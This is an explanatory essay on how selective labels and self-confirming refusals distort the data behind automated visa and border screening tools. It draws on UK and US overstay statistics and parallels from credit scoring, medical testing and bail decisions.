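# Selective labels and self-confirming refusals in automated visa and border screening

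## How visa applications are screened and what is later learned about applicants

A visa is permission to travel to a country for a stated purpose and time, and governments require one from the nationals of some countries and not others. Officials who decide on visa applications are largely forecasting whether a person they have usually never met will keep to the terms of the visit, above all by going home when it ends. In several countries, an automated tool now processes the application before an official does. Some of these tools are statistical models fitted to past cases, but many are just lists of rules. They usually triage applications, sorting them by expected risk or complexity so that officials examine some more closely than others.

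Developers of a screening tool need a record of how earlier cases turned out, but that record is incomplete. A government can find out, at least in principle, whether a visitor it admitted left on time, but not whether an applicant it refused would have done so, because the trip never happens. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded result that a tool predicts or is judged against. Refusals can also be self-confirming. The belief behind a refusal goes untested, and if officials later count the refusal against the same applicant or similar ones, the belief appears better supported. How serious either problem is depends on who checks what and which events are recorded in a database.

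### One application, from form to departure

The British visit visa is a good example because the operation is very large and independent inspectors have described it closely. The visa allows a stay of up to six months and costs £127. In the year to June 2025, the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, recorded 2.78 million outcomes, according to *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026). The ministry issued 2,218,947 visas (79.9%) and refused 553,632 applications (19.9%). Most of the rest were withdrawn or remained open. John Tuckett is the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, but his predecessor, David Bolt, led the inspection.

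The burden of proof is on the applicant. According to *An inspection of visit visa operations*, by an earlier chief inspector (Neal, 2023), the rules require applicants to satisfy an officer that they will leave at the end of the visit, will not live in the UK through repeated visits, will do only what visitors are permitted to do, and can pay for the trip. Applicants fill in a form, provide supporting papers such as bank statements, and give fingerprints. Staff then run compulsory checks. They compare the fingerprints with police records and the immigration system's history of the person, and look up the name in border and visa databases.

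A routing tool called CARS then marks each application as complex or non-complex. Between January 2024 and June 2025, it marked 21.2% of 4.23 million visit applications as complex. Non-complex cases go to junior officers, who have had five days' training and have a daily target of between 35 and 80 decisions. Complex cases go to officers one grade higher, who have had twelve days' training and have a daily target of between 22 and 35. In an eight-hour day, these targets allow between six and about 22 minutes per application.

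An officer with doubts can ask for extra checks, which the Home Office calls enrichment. These are requests for more evidence, calls to a bank or employer to verify a document, and interviews. They take time and often fail. The checking team waits three days for a reply, sends a reminder, waits three more days and records that it could not verify the document. Over eighteen months, 36,263 document checks on visit applications produced no response. Officers on the work visa routes told Tuckett's inspectors that daily targets led them to skip checks they should have made, because issuing the visa was quicker and a deferred case did not count towards the day's total.

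The officer then decides after weighing the applicant's job, money, family ties and travel history. A successful applicant travels, goes through border control on arrival, and later leaves. Officials do not usually watch departures. Airlines and other carriers send their passenger lists to the Home Office, and software tries to match each departure with an earlier arrival. The officer who issued the visa seldom learns what the applicant did afterwards. Enforcement teams do not routinely tell the visa department when they serve removal papers on an overstayer (someone who stays after their permission ends), and officers said they would find such feedback useful.

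Travellers from visa-exempt countries are screened less before they leave home. They apply for a travel authorisation, such as the UK's ETA or the American ESTA, and no officer reviews their bank statements. More of the scrutiny happens at the border. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025), officers at American ports of entry inspect arriving foreigners, take fingerprints and photographs from most of them, and may question them about the purpose of the trip. If officers turn someone back, nobody learns whether that person would have gone home on time, just as with someone refused a visa. A search for contraband does show whether the traveller was carrying any, so the missing results are those of travellers whom officers did not search.

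### What the government can see

The decision (approve or refuse) and the applicant's conduct (comply or breach) combine into four cases. The counts are UK visit visa figures for the year to June 2025.

| | Would comply with the terms | Would breach the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Approved: 2,218,947 | Correct approval. Travel records should show a departure on time. | Mistaken approval. Shows up if records or officials catch the breach. |
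| Refused: 553,632 | Mistaken refusal. No record of conduct. | Correct refusal. No record of conduct. |

The Home Office knows that it made 553,632 refusals that year, but not how many were mistaken. From the count alone, the number could be anywhere from zero to 553,632. Better exit data would not narrow this range. It would only improve what is known about people who were granted visas, and some of them never travel.

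The people who run a screening system can measure the share of admitted visitors who breach their terms, and they can usually lower that share by refusing more of the applicants they think risky. Some of those refusals will be mistaken, but the mistakes do not appear in any statistic. Tuckett notes that, for inspectors too, the effectiveness of refusals is "hard to prove", while it is easier to see where granting visas to some group has led to trouble.

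A few refused applicants are later granted visas. On some routes they can ask for an administrative review, which looks for caseworking errors, and over eighteen months such reviews overturned 4,229 refusals of people applying from abroad. Of these, 391 concerned visas for short English courses. Managers said that a "very high percentage" of those students went on to claim asylum, and took this as a reason to make refusals more robust. This is some evidence that officers had judged those students correctly, but the actual percentage is not given. The students had also all contested a refusal and won, on a route with a sudden surge of applications that the Home Office judged poor, so their outcomes are weak evidence about half a million refused visitors.

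### Three kinds of label

The officer's decision is the most tempting label to use because every concluded application has one. That decision is an opinion, formed quickly and often without the checks that might have changed it. For quality control, a supervisor grades a sample of decisions from correct down to fail against marking standards for each type of visa, without considering how the applicant later behaved. A tool could therefore predict officers' decisions perfectly without being able to predict what applicants will do.

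Later conduct is closer to what the government wants to know, but it exists only for people who were let in. It includes overstaying, illegal work and, in British practice, asylum claims. Asylum claims dominate because claimants give fingerprints, the system matches these to old visa applications, and the visa department gets a weekly report. A senior manager told the inspectors that no comparable tool exists for overstaying. The Home Office therefore builds the risk profiles behind CARS from asylum claims and refusals for deception, and leaves out overstaying because it does not trust the data.

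Findings of deception, such as a forged bank statement or a concealed fact, are useful because officials can make them about people they refuse as well as people they admit. But officials find deception mainly where they look for it, and they can look very unevenly, as they did with Britain's temporary work visas. Between January 2024 and June 2025 they selected 5,415 applicants on these routes for interview and refused 66.3% of them, while the refusal rate for all temporary work visas in the year to June 2025 was 8.3%. Only two of the 5,415 were seasonal farm workers, although officials processed 65,461 seasonal applications. The rules gave officers no test of "genuineness" to apply to seasonal workers, so they saw no point in questioning them. The gap in refusal rates must partly reflect the suspicion that led to the interviews, and may also reflect what the interviews uncovered, but the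 figures do not separate the two. Nor is every refusal after an interview a finding of deception. Still, because so few seasonal workers were selected for interview, a low count of detected problems among them is not proof of honesty. Even when officials do find a forged document, it does not establish whether the applicant would have gone home.

### Whether an asylum claim is a failed decision

The same senior manager said that if a visa holder claims asylum within twelve months of getting the visa, the department assumes the person never meant to comply. There is a case for this assumption, because visitors have to persuade an officer that they will leave, and someone who boards the plane already planning to seek asylum has misled that officer. Claims are also expensive for the state, which managers gave as one reason for watching them so closely.

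The assumption still combines three separate questions. The first is what the applicant intended on the day of applying. An asylum claim eight months later is weak evidence of that, because wars can start and governments can fall in the meantime, and Tuckett lists political and security changes at home among the possible reasons for not leaving. The second is whether the person broke any rule. Seeking asylum is a legal right, and a person who claims it while their visa is still valid has not overstayed. The third is whether the government would have been better off refusing the visa. When a claim succeeds, the state recognises that the person needed protection, while its visa department records the approval as a harm.

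A count of asylum claims is a sensible statistic for planning, such as forecasting how many claims next year's visas will generate, but it is a poor measure of officers' mistakes. A tool built to predict asylum claims will tend to rate people as risky when they come from places that people have good reason to flee, however honest the individual applicant is. The table defines a mistaken approval as one followed by a breach of the terms of entry, so an asylum claim by itself should not count as evidence of a mistaken approval.

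Managers replied that the distinction hardly matters in practice, because so few overstayers with visas fail to claim asylum that missing data on the rest makes little difference. There may be few of them, but the department has no way of knowing. The inspectors sampled 100 visa holders on short-term routes who had received removal notices for overstaying, and 85 of them had claimed asylum. However, the Home Office was alerted to 53 of the 100 by the asylum claim itself, to 15 by an application for help with returning home, and to only three by exit data. An overstayer who applies for nothing and never meets the police has little chance of entering such a sample.

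### Why British records of departures are so poor

Even for people who were granted visas, it is not always known whether they left on time. Between 2016 and 2020 the Home Office published yearly results from its exit checks, which used a system called Initial Status Analysis to match passenger lists to arrivals and visas. The last edition covered 1.9 million people whose visas expired between April 2019 and March 2020 and were not extended. Of these, 95.2% had left in time and 0.4% had left late. For the remaining 4.4%, about 84,000 people, the system found no departure. The overstay rate was therefore between 0.4%, if all of them left on time, and 4.8%, if all of them stayed. The higher figure is twelve times the lower, and the data cannot narrow the range.

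The Home Office has published no exit-check data since. It cited the pandemic, Brexit and changes to its casework systems, but the inspectors understood that the real issue was weaknesses in the matching data.

Departures can be missed for several reasons. Carriers send wrong data, in one case confusing Niger with Nigeria. Dual nationals arrive on one passport and leave on another. The Common Travel Area, which joins the UK to Ireland, the Isle of Man, Guernsey and Jersey, has no routine immigration controls on its internal routes, so a visitor who goes home through Dublin may never appear to have left. Staff told the inspectors that the database still listed an international figure as a probable overstayer in Britain, even though they had seen the person on news broadcasts from abroad. In a small trial, the Home Office contacted 500 potential overstayers and found that a quarter had already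 left.

One traveller with an address in Ireland held a UK visit visa valid from June to December 2023. She flew to the UK from Dublin that June and returned the same month, then changed planes at a UK airport twice in November on trips between Dublin and India. In September 2024 the Home Office notified her that it considered her an immigration offender liable to removal from the UK. It later accepted that she had never overstayed and that its own files already held the evidence. Her record carried the "probable overstayer" flag until late October 2024, and any officer handling a new application could have seen it.

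A separate error affects people who apply to extend their stay before their permission runs out. Section 3C of the Immigration Act 1971 extends the old permission until the Home Office decides, but staff do not record this consistently, so someone waiting lawfully for a decision can show up as an overstayer. Advisers described families in which some members' online records showed the extension while others' showed an expired visa. Visa officers told the inspectors that they had stopped trusting the flag and ignored it.

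The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which estimates migration from the same data, makes the opposite assumption. Where it finds no last departure, it assumes the person left when their visa ended, according to *FOI reference*, its 2026 reply to a freedom of information request. The reply adds that some departures are missing because people die in the country, and that ONS is working on ways to separate missing data, lawful waiting and real overstaying. The same blank field therefore counts as a probable overstay in the Home Office's casework system and as an emigration in the national statistics. A replacement for the matching system, called Counting In, Counting Out, was due to be fully running in the second quarter of 2026, though staff expected it to keep missing some departures through the Common Travel Area.

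### How the United States counts

American officials work with similar data and do publish a rate. The latest report from U.S. Customs and Border Protection covers 46,657,108 stays by people who arrived by air or sea and were due to leave in the twelve months to September 2024. The agency counted 538,548 overstays, or 1.15%. In 55,594 of these cases, the person left late. The other 482,954, or 1.04% of all stays, are "suspected in-country overstays", for which the agency found no departure, extension or change of status.

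Britain calls this category unmatched, and it shrinks as more records are matched. By 6 February 2025 the suspected group had fallen to 427,204, or 0.92%. Earlier figures fell much further. According to NFAP (2025), a policy group critical of that year's US travel ban, the suspected rate for holders of business and tourist visas fell from 6.94% at the end of fiscal 2022 to 3.87% fifteen months later. NFAP uses this to argue that the overstay rates cited to justify the ban were much too high. The drop does show that an early rate can badly overstate overstaying, but not how many of the remaining 3.87% had really stayed.

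The suspected overstays also include 28,282 stays, about 6% of the total, by people whom the agency identified as eligible for Temporary Protected Status, which lets nationals of countries in crisis remain temporarily. These stays raise a question similar to the one about asylum.

The American figure of 1.04% and Britain's 4.4% are not directly comparable. The American figure counts entries, so a business traveller who comes and goes ten times adds ten compliant stays, while the British figure counts people whose visas had expired. The American total also includes millions of Canadians and visa-exempt Europeans, and excludes everyone who arrived by land, where departures are hardest to record. Canada sends its entry records to the US, which uses them as exit records. Nothing as complete exists for Mexico, and the agency often closes an old arrival record only when the same person next enters.

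In the American figures, visitors from visa-waiver countries overstayed at a rate of 0.49%. Visitors from other countries, excluding Canada and Mexico, had to pass a visa check and overstayed at a rate of 2.33%, nearly five times as high. The two groups come from different countries, and nobody knows how the refused applicants would have behaved, so the comparison does not show that visa checks achieve nothing or that they should be stricter.

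Few suspected overstays are investigated. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security examined 3,145,375 overstay leads that reached the immigration enforcement agency in fiscal years 2021 to 2024, and the department's summary of the findings appears in IANS's *US watchdog flags handling of visa overstays* (2026). The enforcement agency classed 96.7% of the leads as non-priority and passed 2,837,188 of those to its removal branch, which investigated five. It opened 496 investigations from the 104,049 leads it treated as possible security or safety concerns. For almost everyone else, the label "suspected overstay" rests on an arrival record that a computer could not match to a departure.

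## The selective labels problem

Even perfect departure records would not show how refused applicants would have behaved if admitted. Some notation helps specify what information is missing and when its absence does no harm.

### What the records can supply

X is everything on file about an applicant when the officer decides, such as nationality, age, savings and earlier trips. D is the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Y is the applicant's conduct if admitted, with 1 for a breach of the terms and 0 for compliance. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (Khan, Tamer and Yao, 2025) uses the same set-up for bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. There, Y is 0 or 1 if D = 1, and "not observed" if D = 0.

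The developers of a screening tool want P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X would breach if admitted. (The bar reads "given".) What they can calculate from past cases is P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the probability of a breach among applicants with those features whom officers approved. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained this way answers a question about people whom a human has already picked out. Its users then apply the answer to everybody. One identity links the two quantities:

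P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

Officials can count approvals and refusals for any X and, with good exit data, measure breaches among approved applicants. The remaining term, P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), is the breach rate that refused applicants would have had if approved, which officials cannot measure by collecting more data about approved applicants.

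P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | X) if two conditions hold. The first is no hidden information, which means that among applicants with the same X, the decision is unrelated to how they would behave. This fails if officers act on relevant information that is missing from the file. The second is overlap, which means that officers approve at least some applicants at every value of X. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under slightly stricter versions of these conditions, but only a range when the decision-maker knows things that the dataset lacks.

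In practice it is hard to have both overlap and no hidden information. If a fixed rule decides on recorded features alone, there is no hidden information, but the rule refuses everyone on the wrong side of its threshold, so overlap fails. Officers with discretion will approve some applicants of almost every kind, but often for reasons they do not record. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the same choice in lending. There is no hidden information if a lender always follows its scoring model, but there is if staff overrule the model because of something that is not among its inputs, such as a court judgment.

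Hidden information can even reverse a ranking of risks. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, derive this for medical tests from Bayes' rule. Adapted to visas, their formula says that, among applicants with the same X,

odds of breach among the approved = odds of breach among all × P(D = 1 | X, Y = 1) / P(D = 1 | X, Y = 0)

If officers can tell future breachers from other applicants only through the recorded information X, the fraction is 1 and the approved cases are a fair guide. Suppose instead that 100 applicants have low savings and 30 of them would breach. Officers phone every employer, keep no usable record of the calls, and approve the 40 applicants whose employers reassure them. Two of the 40 breach. Officers have therefore approved 2 of the 30 potential breachers and 38 of the 70 others, and the fraction, which is the first approval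 rate divided by the second, is about 0.12. The odds of a breach are 30 to 70 among all 100 applicants but 2 to 38 among those approved, so the data show a breach rate of 5% when the true rate is 30%. Suppose officers also approve 100 applicants with high savings without phoning anyone, and 10 breach. A model fitted to the approved cases would rate applicants with low savings as the safer group. If the government then dropped the phone calls and relied on the model, it would expect 5 of every 100 applicants with low savings to breach, but 30 would.

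### A thousand applicants

Of 1,000 applicants, officers approve 800 and refuse 200. Forty of the 800 approved (5%) breach the terms of entry. The table gives four possibilities for the 200 refused.

| Refused applicants who would have breached | Breach rate for all 1,000 | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 200 (100%) |
| 10 | 5% | 190 (95%) |
| 100 | 14% | 100 (50%) |
| 200 | 24% | 0 (0%) |

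The government's files would look the same in all four rows. The breach rate for all applicants therefore lies between 4% and 24%, and the share of refusals that were mistaken lies between 0% and 100%. Statisticians call these worst-case bounds. The lower bound on the breach rate is the number of observed breaches divided by the number of applicants, and the upper bound also counts every refused applicant as a breach. The gap between them always equals the share refused, here 20 percentage points, and more applicants in the same proportions would not narrow it. Britain's refusal rate of 19.9% for visit visas therefore leaves a range of about 20 points, however good the exit data. *Hidden Tails* (2026) derives bounds of this kind for another measure of risk, the average loss among the worst cases.

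Neither extreme is plausible. If none of the 200 refused applicants would have breached, officers would have done worse than a lottery, and if all of them would have, every refusal would have been correct. But ruling out the extremes requires an assumption about officers' judgment, and a modest one barely narrows the range. If we assume only that refused applicants are at least as likely to breach as approved ones, the overall breach rate is between 5% and 24%, and up to 95% of refusals could still be mistaken.

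A lender can estimate how many of its refusals were mistaken by approving some applications at random. Kozodoi and colleagues used records from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications this way. Of these loans, 66% defaulted, against 39% of those it had approved in the normal way. The company had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If those figures describe the same population, between 73% and 84% of the people it refused would have defaulted, and between 16% and 27% would have repaid. Its refusals were therefore better than chance, but about a fifth of them were probably mistaken. These percentages do not carry over to visa officers, who forecast something different using different evidence.

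### Why accuracy on approved cases says nothing about refusals

A crude tool that predicts that everyone will comply is right about 760 of the 800 approved applicants, an accuracy of 95%. Its accuracy on all 1,000 applicants could be anything from 76% to 96%, depending on how many of the 200 refused applicants would have complied. Two better tools could make identical predictions for the approved applicants, while one predicts that all the refused applicants would breach and the other predicts that none would. These tools would get the same score on every test that the records allow, even though they disagree about every refusal. Without some assumption that connects the two groups, a tool's score on approved cases is no evidence of its accuracy on refused ones.

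How badly such a score misleads in practice depends on how the decisions were made, and researchers can measure this only where they have the missing outcomes or a substitute. *Does Reject Inference Really Improve the Performance of Application Scoring Models?* (Crook and Banasik, 2002) reports the mildest result, using a rare dataset from a British lender that had taken on customers it would normally have rejected. A model fitted to the normally acceptable customers classified 76.19% of them correctly, but only 70.83% of all applicants. Its ability to rank people by risk hardly suffered. This is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen bad case as riskier than a randomly chosen good one (0.5 is no better than chance). The model's AUROC was 0.793 among acceptable customers and 0.782 among all applicants, and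 fitting a model to everybody raised the latter figure only to 0.784. Hidden information could have had little effect here, because the lender's decisions came from a statistical model that nobody overruled, and Crook and Banasik had almost all of its variables.

Test results can mislead even when no information is hidden, however. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that had every relevant feature on file and kept retraining its model on its own accepted customers. When tested on accepted customers, the model appeared to let through about 1.4% bad loans, but on a representative sample of applicants the figure was about 21%. The model had already rated the accepted customers safest, so testing on them left out most of the difficult cases.

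Schubert and colleagues found a worse failure in hospital data. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs) from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict who would then need a stent or bypass surgery. The models' AUROC was 0.740 to 0.770 among tested patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested ones, so in the second group they tended to rank the wrong people as high-risk. Because nobody knew the state of the untested patients' arteries, the researchers used major cardiac events in the next 30 days as a substitute outcome. That substitution may explain some of the drop, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because models trained on types of heart attack that do show up on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709.

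### From rejected borrowers to bail

Lenders were discussing the problem by the 1970s. They wanted models that could assess everyone who applied for credit, but they had repayment records only for the applicants they had accepted. They called estimating how the others would have repaid "reject inference". David Hand and William Henley, reviewing the methods in *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993), began by observing that the status of rejected applicants "will never be known". Economists studying wages had a similar problem in the 1970s, because people without jobs have no wage to record, and James Heckman and others built statistical models of who gets into the data.

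In medicine the problem is called verification bias. Some patients who take a cheap first test go on to a definitive one, and researchers judge the first test only by the patients who had both. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, traces the idea to papers from 1978 and 1983 and gives an example in which 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The first test catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. Doctors give the definitive test to everyone with a positive result but only one in ten of the rest, so they find just 2 of the 20 missed cases. The first test then seems to catch 80 of 82 ill patients, or 98%, when it actually catches 80%. It also seems to clear only 47% of healthy people instead of 90%, because most of those it cleared never had the second test.

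Alonzo also describes a study of a heart scan in which only 78 of 487 patients had the definitive examination. Among those 78, the scan caught 74.1% of the people with coronary disease and cleared 65.0% of those without it. Correcting these figures on the assumption of no hidden information changed them to 24.0% and 94.4%. Worst-case bounds on the share of ill patients caught were about 10% and 83%. Whichever unexamined patients had the disease, the two uncorrected figures could not both be true of all 487 patients.

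Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem its present name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). They wanted to know whether a model could predict better than judges which defendants would fail to return to court. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have come back. Judges also see things in the courtroom that are not in the data, so the released defendants may differ from the jailed ones even when their files look alike. Much of the older work on credit and medical tests had assumed that there were no such unrecorded differences. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

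### Lost records, new populations and wrong labels

Selective labels are easy to confuse with other faults in data, but the remedies differ. A visitor who flies home through Dublin may not appear in British exit data, but she did leave, and a better database or a phone call could confirm it. A refused applicant has no departure to record, so better record-keeping cannot show whether she would have left.

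Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. As Kozodoi and colleagues define the terms, labels are missing completely at random if every case has the same chance of lacking one. They are missing at random if that chance depends only on recorded features, which is the same as the condition of no hidden information. They are missing not at random if the chance depends on the outcome itself in ways that the features do not explain. Selective labels can fall into either of the last two classes, and lenders usually cannot tell which without the unrecorded facts. Selective labels differ from other missing data in their cause. Officers withhold approval because they expect a breach, so labels are missing most often where officers believed the risk was highest.

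The selective labels problem differs from a change in population. A tool fitted to applicants from 2019 may do badly on those of 2026 because different people now apply or because conditions in their countries have changed. Such a failure can become apparent on its own once outcomes arrive. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used hospital sepsis alarm that missed 67% of patients with the condition when outsiders tested it. The testers could discover this because they knew which patients had sepsis. With selective labels, the population may not have changed, and waiting longer brings no outcomes for the people refused.

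Labels can also be present but wrong, such as a "probable overstayer" flag on someone who left on time. Some wrong labels come from filling in missing ones with a convenient value. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study medical datasets in which untested patients count as healthy. Doctors test women too rarely for heart disease, so a model trained on such data may recommend fewer tests for women and make the undertesting worse. In screening, the convenient value tends to be the opposite one, and a refusal counts as a bad outcome. When Kozodoi and colleagues labelled every rejected borrower as a defaulter, they got the worst of the ten models they compared, with an AUROC of 0.668 against 0.798 for a model that ignored the rejected borrowers.

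### Why reweighting cannot help with applicants whom officers always refuse

The standard way to correct an unrepresentative sample is to give more weight to the kinds of people it contains too few of. Crook and Banasik explain that lenders do this by sorting applicants into bands by their chance of acceptance. In a band with A accepted and R rejected applicants, each accepted applicant counts as (A + R)/A people. The method assumes that the rejected applicants in a band would have behaved like the accepted ones, which again means assuming there is no hidden information.

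Suppose that 850 of the 1,000 visa applicants come from country P and 150 from country Q. Officers refuse 50 people from P and all 150 from Q. Reweighting counts each of the 800 approved applicants, all from P, as 850/800, or 1.0625 people, so the 40 breaches become 42.5. That is a reasonable estimate for P if hidden information played no part in the refusals. Reweighting can't produce an estimate for Q, because nobody from Q was approved and the weight would be 150 divided by zero. The overall breach rate is therefore between 4.25%, if nobody from Q would have breached, and 19.25%, if everybody would have.

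De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that such gaps are normal under selective labels, because the cases that humans find easiest to refuse never enter the training data. For example, a defendant arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for bail. Chang and Wiens similarly argue that sharp thresholds leave gaps in the data. Approving a few applicants does not fully close a gap. If officers approve one in a hundred, that person's conduct has to represent a hundred people's, and the estimate changes greatly depending on whether that person leaves the country.

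A model will still score an applicant from country Q by extending patterns it learned from country P. The score may be right, but there is no way to check it from the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues demonstrated this problem with records from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They altered the data so that staff investigated only the cases they were most likely to pursue, and all the other cases were harmless. A model trained on the investigated cases failed to recognise the rest as low-risk, and tests on investigated cases did not reveal the failure. In visa screening, such a mistake would put a whole nationality in the wrong risk group. Repeated use can make the model less accurate. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a case in which retraining only on accepted people leads to a model arbitrarily far from the correct one.

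### Does a refused applicant have an outcome at all?

A sceptic could reject the whole framework because a refused applicant never travels, so there is no conduct for anyone to be wrong about. She may not have decided whether to go home, and a job offer or a coup could have settled it either way. On this view, there is no fact about whether she would have complied, so the blank outcome in her record is not missing information.

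The comparison with medicine makes the objection look stronger. A patient who never has an angiogram still has a blocked artery or does not, whereas the refused visitor's behaviour never happens. But some medical cases are closer to hers. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with forecasts of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients ever have an outcome to observe. For the others, it evaluates models against experts' guesses about what would have happened. That is a workable compromise in a hospital, but in a visa office the available experts are colleagues of the officer who made the refusal and would mostly repeat that officer's opinion.

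Taken to its conclusion, though, the objection rules out correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. British rules require officers to refuse a visitor who has not satisfied them that she will leave. If there is no truth, or even a probability, about what she would do once admitted, the officer had nothing to forecast, and the government cannot say that refusals prevent overstaying.

The argument of this section also does not require a fixed fact about what each person would do. Suppose each of the 200 refused applicants has only some chance of breaching, and these chances average 30%. Then we should expect about 140 of them to comply if admitted, even if nobody could say which 140. Monedo's experiment measured an average of this kind. Before it lent to those 1,967 people, nobody could have said who would repay, and some of them may not have known themselves. By lending to them, the company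 found that 66% defaulted.

The sceptic is right that nobody can establish that a particular applicant was refused by mistake; the data can support only a probability. The hypothetical also needs to specify how many more people would be admitted. Admitting all 200 differs from admitting a few more under the present rules, since word of an easier visa could change who applies. A refusal can be mistaken in this sense even when the officer applies the rules correctly. The applicant has the burden of proof, so an officer can properly refuse someone whose file contains little evidence but who would have flown home on time.

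## Why a mistaken refusal goes uncorrected

When a government refuses someone who would have gone home on time, it never sees her do so, which is the one observation that could have revealed its mistake. If it goes on to refuse everyone like her, it learns nothing more about such people and may hold the same belief about them ten years later. This is the first way a refusal can be self-confirming, since the belief behind it is never tested. Officials can also count past refusals as evidence of risk, but an untested belief can last even if they don't.

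Mistaken approvals are easier to correct because the visitor travels. If she breaches the terms of her stay and the breach is recorded, officials learn something about applicants like her, and they learn more from each similar applicant they admit.

### A rule based on the first 20 visitors

Suppose a government admits the first 20 applicants from every group, such as the nationals of one country, and then calculates each group's breach rate. If the rate exceeds 10%, officers refuse the group from then on. Otherwise they keep admitting its members and apply the rule again to each new batch of 20. Assume for now that exit records are perfect and that each visitor behaves independently. Two breaches in 20 is exactly 10%, so officers refuse a group only if a batch has at least three.

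A group with a true breach rate of 5% will have one breach among 20 visitors on average, but the number varies by luck. The chance of exactly k breaches is

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(20 − k)

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 20. This gives 35.8% for no breaches, 37.7% for one and 18.9% for two, which leaves about 7.5% for three or more. About one such group in 13 is therefore shut out by bad luck. Its recorded breach rate is then at least 15%, three times the true rate, and no later visitor can bring it down.

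A group with a true rate of 15% has about a 40% chance of passing the first review. This error is much more common, but it does not last, because officers keep admitting people from the group and seeing what they do.

| Chance that officers still admit the group | True breach rate 5% | True breach rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 review | 92.5% | 40.5% |
| After 2 reviews | 85.5% | 16.4% |
| After 5 reviews | 67.5% | 1.1% |

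By the fifth review, the rule has excluded nearly all the high-risk groups, but also about a third of the low-risk ones, because a low-risk group can fail at any review and then never gets another chance. If the rule counts all of a group's visitors since the start, instead of only the latest 20, the chance of exclusion rises more slowly, though it still cannot fall. For the 5% group, it rises from 7.5% at the first review to only 9.7% by the second.

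Even a single review biases the records. Across many groups with a true rate of 5%, the recorded rate settles near 5% for groups still admitted but stays at about 16% on average for excluded groups, so the overall average is nearly 6%. Every entry is accurate, but the excluded groups had high recorded rates by chance, and they no longer add the entries that would bring those rates closer to 5%.

The share of excluded groups that are really low-risk depends on how common low-risk groups are overall. If half of all groups have a true breach rate of 5% and the other half have 15%, about 11% of the groups excluded at the first review are low-risk, so most exclusions are correct. If nine in ten groups are low-risk, 53% of the excluded groups are low-risk. The government cannot tell which situation it is in by looking at the excluded groups alone, because a low-risk group and a high-risk group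 that each had three breaches in 20 have the same record.

The error here is putting a group on the wrong side of the 10% line. Many individual refusals are mistaken even when the rule classifies the group correctly, because 85 of every 100 people in the 15% group would have complied. More data would not settle where to draw the line, because that is a policy choice.

The contrast between the two errors also depends on decent exit records. If officials detect only one breach in three, a group with a true breach rate of 15% appears to have a rate of 5%, and they may never notice. False alarms instead inflate the apparent rate. If 5% of a group's visitors breach and another 5% leave by a route that the exit data miss, the group's breach rate appears to be 10%, and its chance of exclusion at the first review rises from 7.5% to 32%. Once officers refuse the group, they get no new departures that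 could show the matching was at fault.

### Why bad first experiences persist

Organisation theorists call this pattern the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. Denrell and March (2001) showed in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* that it follows from the ordinary practice of repeating what has worked and dropping what has not. A learner who overrates an option discovers the mistake by continuing to choose it, but one who underrates an option stops choosing it and doesn't find out. The resulting bias is strongest against options that are new or have variable results, so a learner can look timid or prejudiced without having started out that way.

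In visa screening, groups with few past visitors are the most exposed to bad luck. If the government judged a group on five visitors instead of 20, a single breach would put its observed breach rate at 20%, above the 10% limit. A group with a true rate of 5% would then have a 23% chance of exclusion.

Better statistics reduce the problem but don't remove it. Suppose the government knows that nine groups in ten have a true breach rate of 5% and the rest have 15%. After three breaches in 20, Bayes' rule gives a 69% chance that the group is one of the low-risk ones, and its expected breach rate is about 8%. A government that reasoned this way would keep admitting the group, and would exclude it only after four breaches in 20, when the expected rate passes 10%. The chance of wrongly excluding a 5% group at the first review would fall from 7.5% to 1.6%, but a group that did have four breaches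 would still remain excluded. *The Hot Stove Effect*, a 2023 book chapter, notes more generally that even a rational algorithm can have this bias. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* proves that most Bayesian learners underestimate the value of an option.

The government could also wait for more evidence. If it admitted 100 people from each group before applying the 10% rule, a group with a true rate of 5% would have only about a 1% chance of exclusion. But a group with a true rate of 15% would produce 15 breaches on average before the first review, instead of three, and would still have about a 10% chance of passing. Denrell and March likewise found that, in general, slower or less precise learning protects good options from hasty rejection but keeps bad ones in use for longer.

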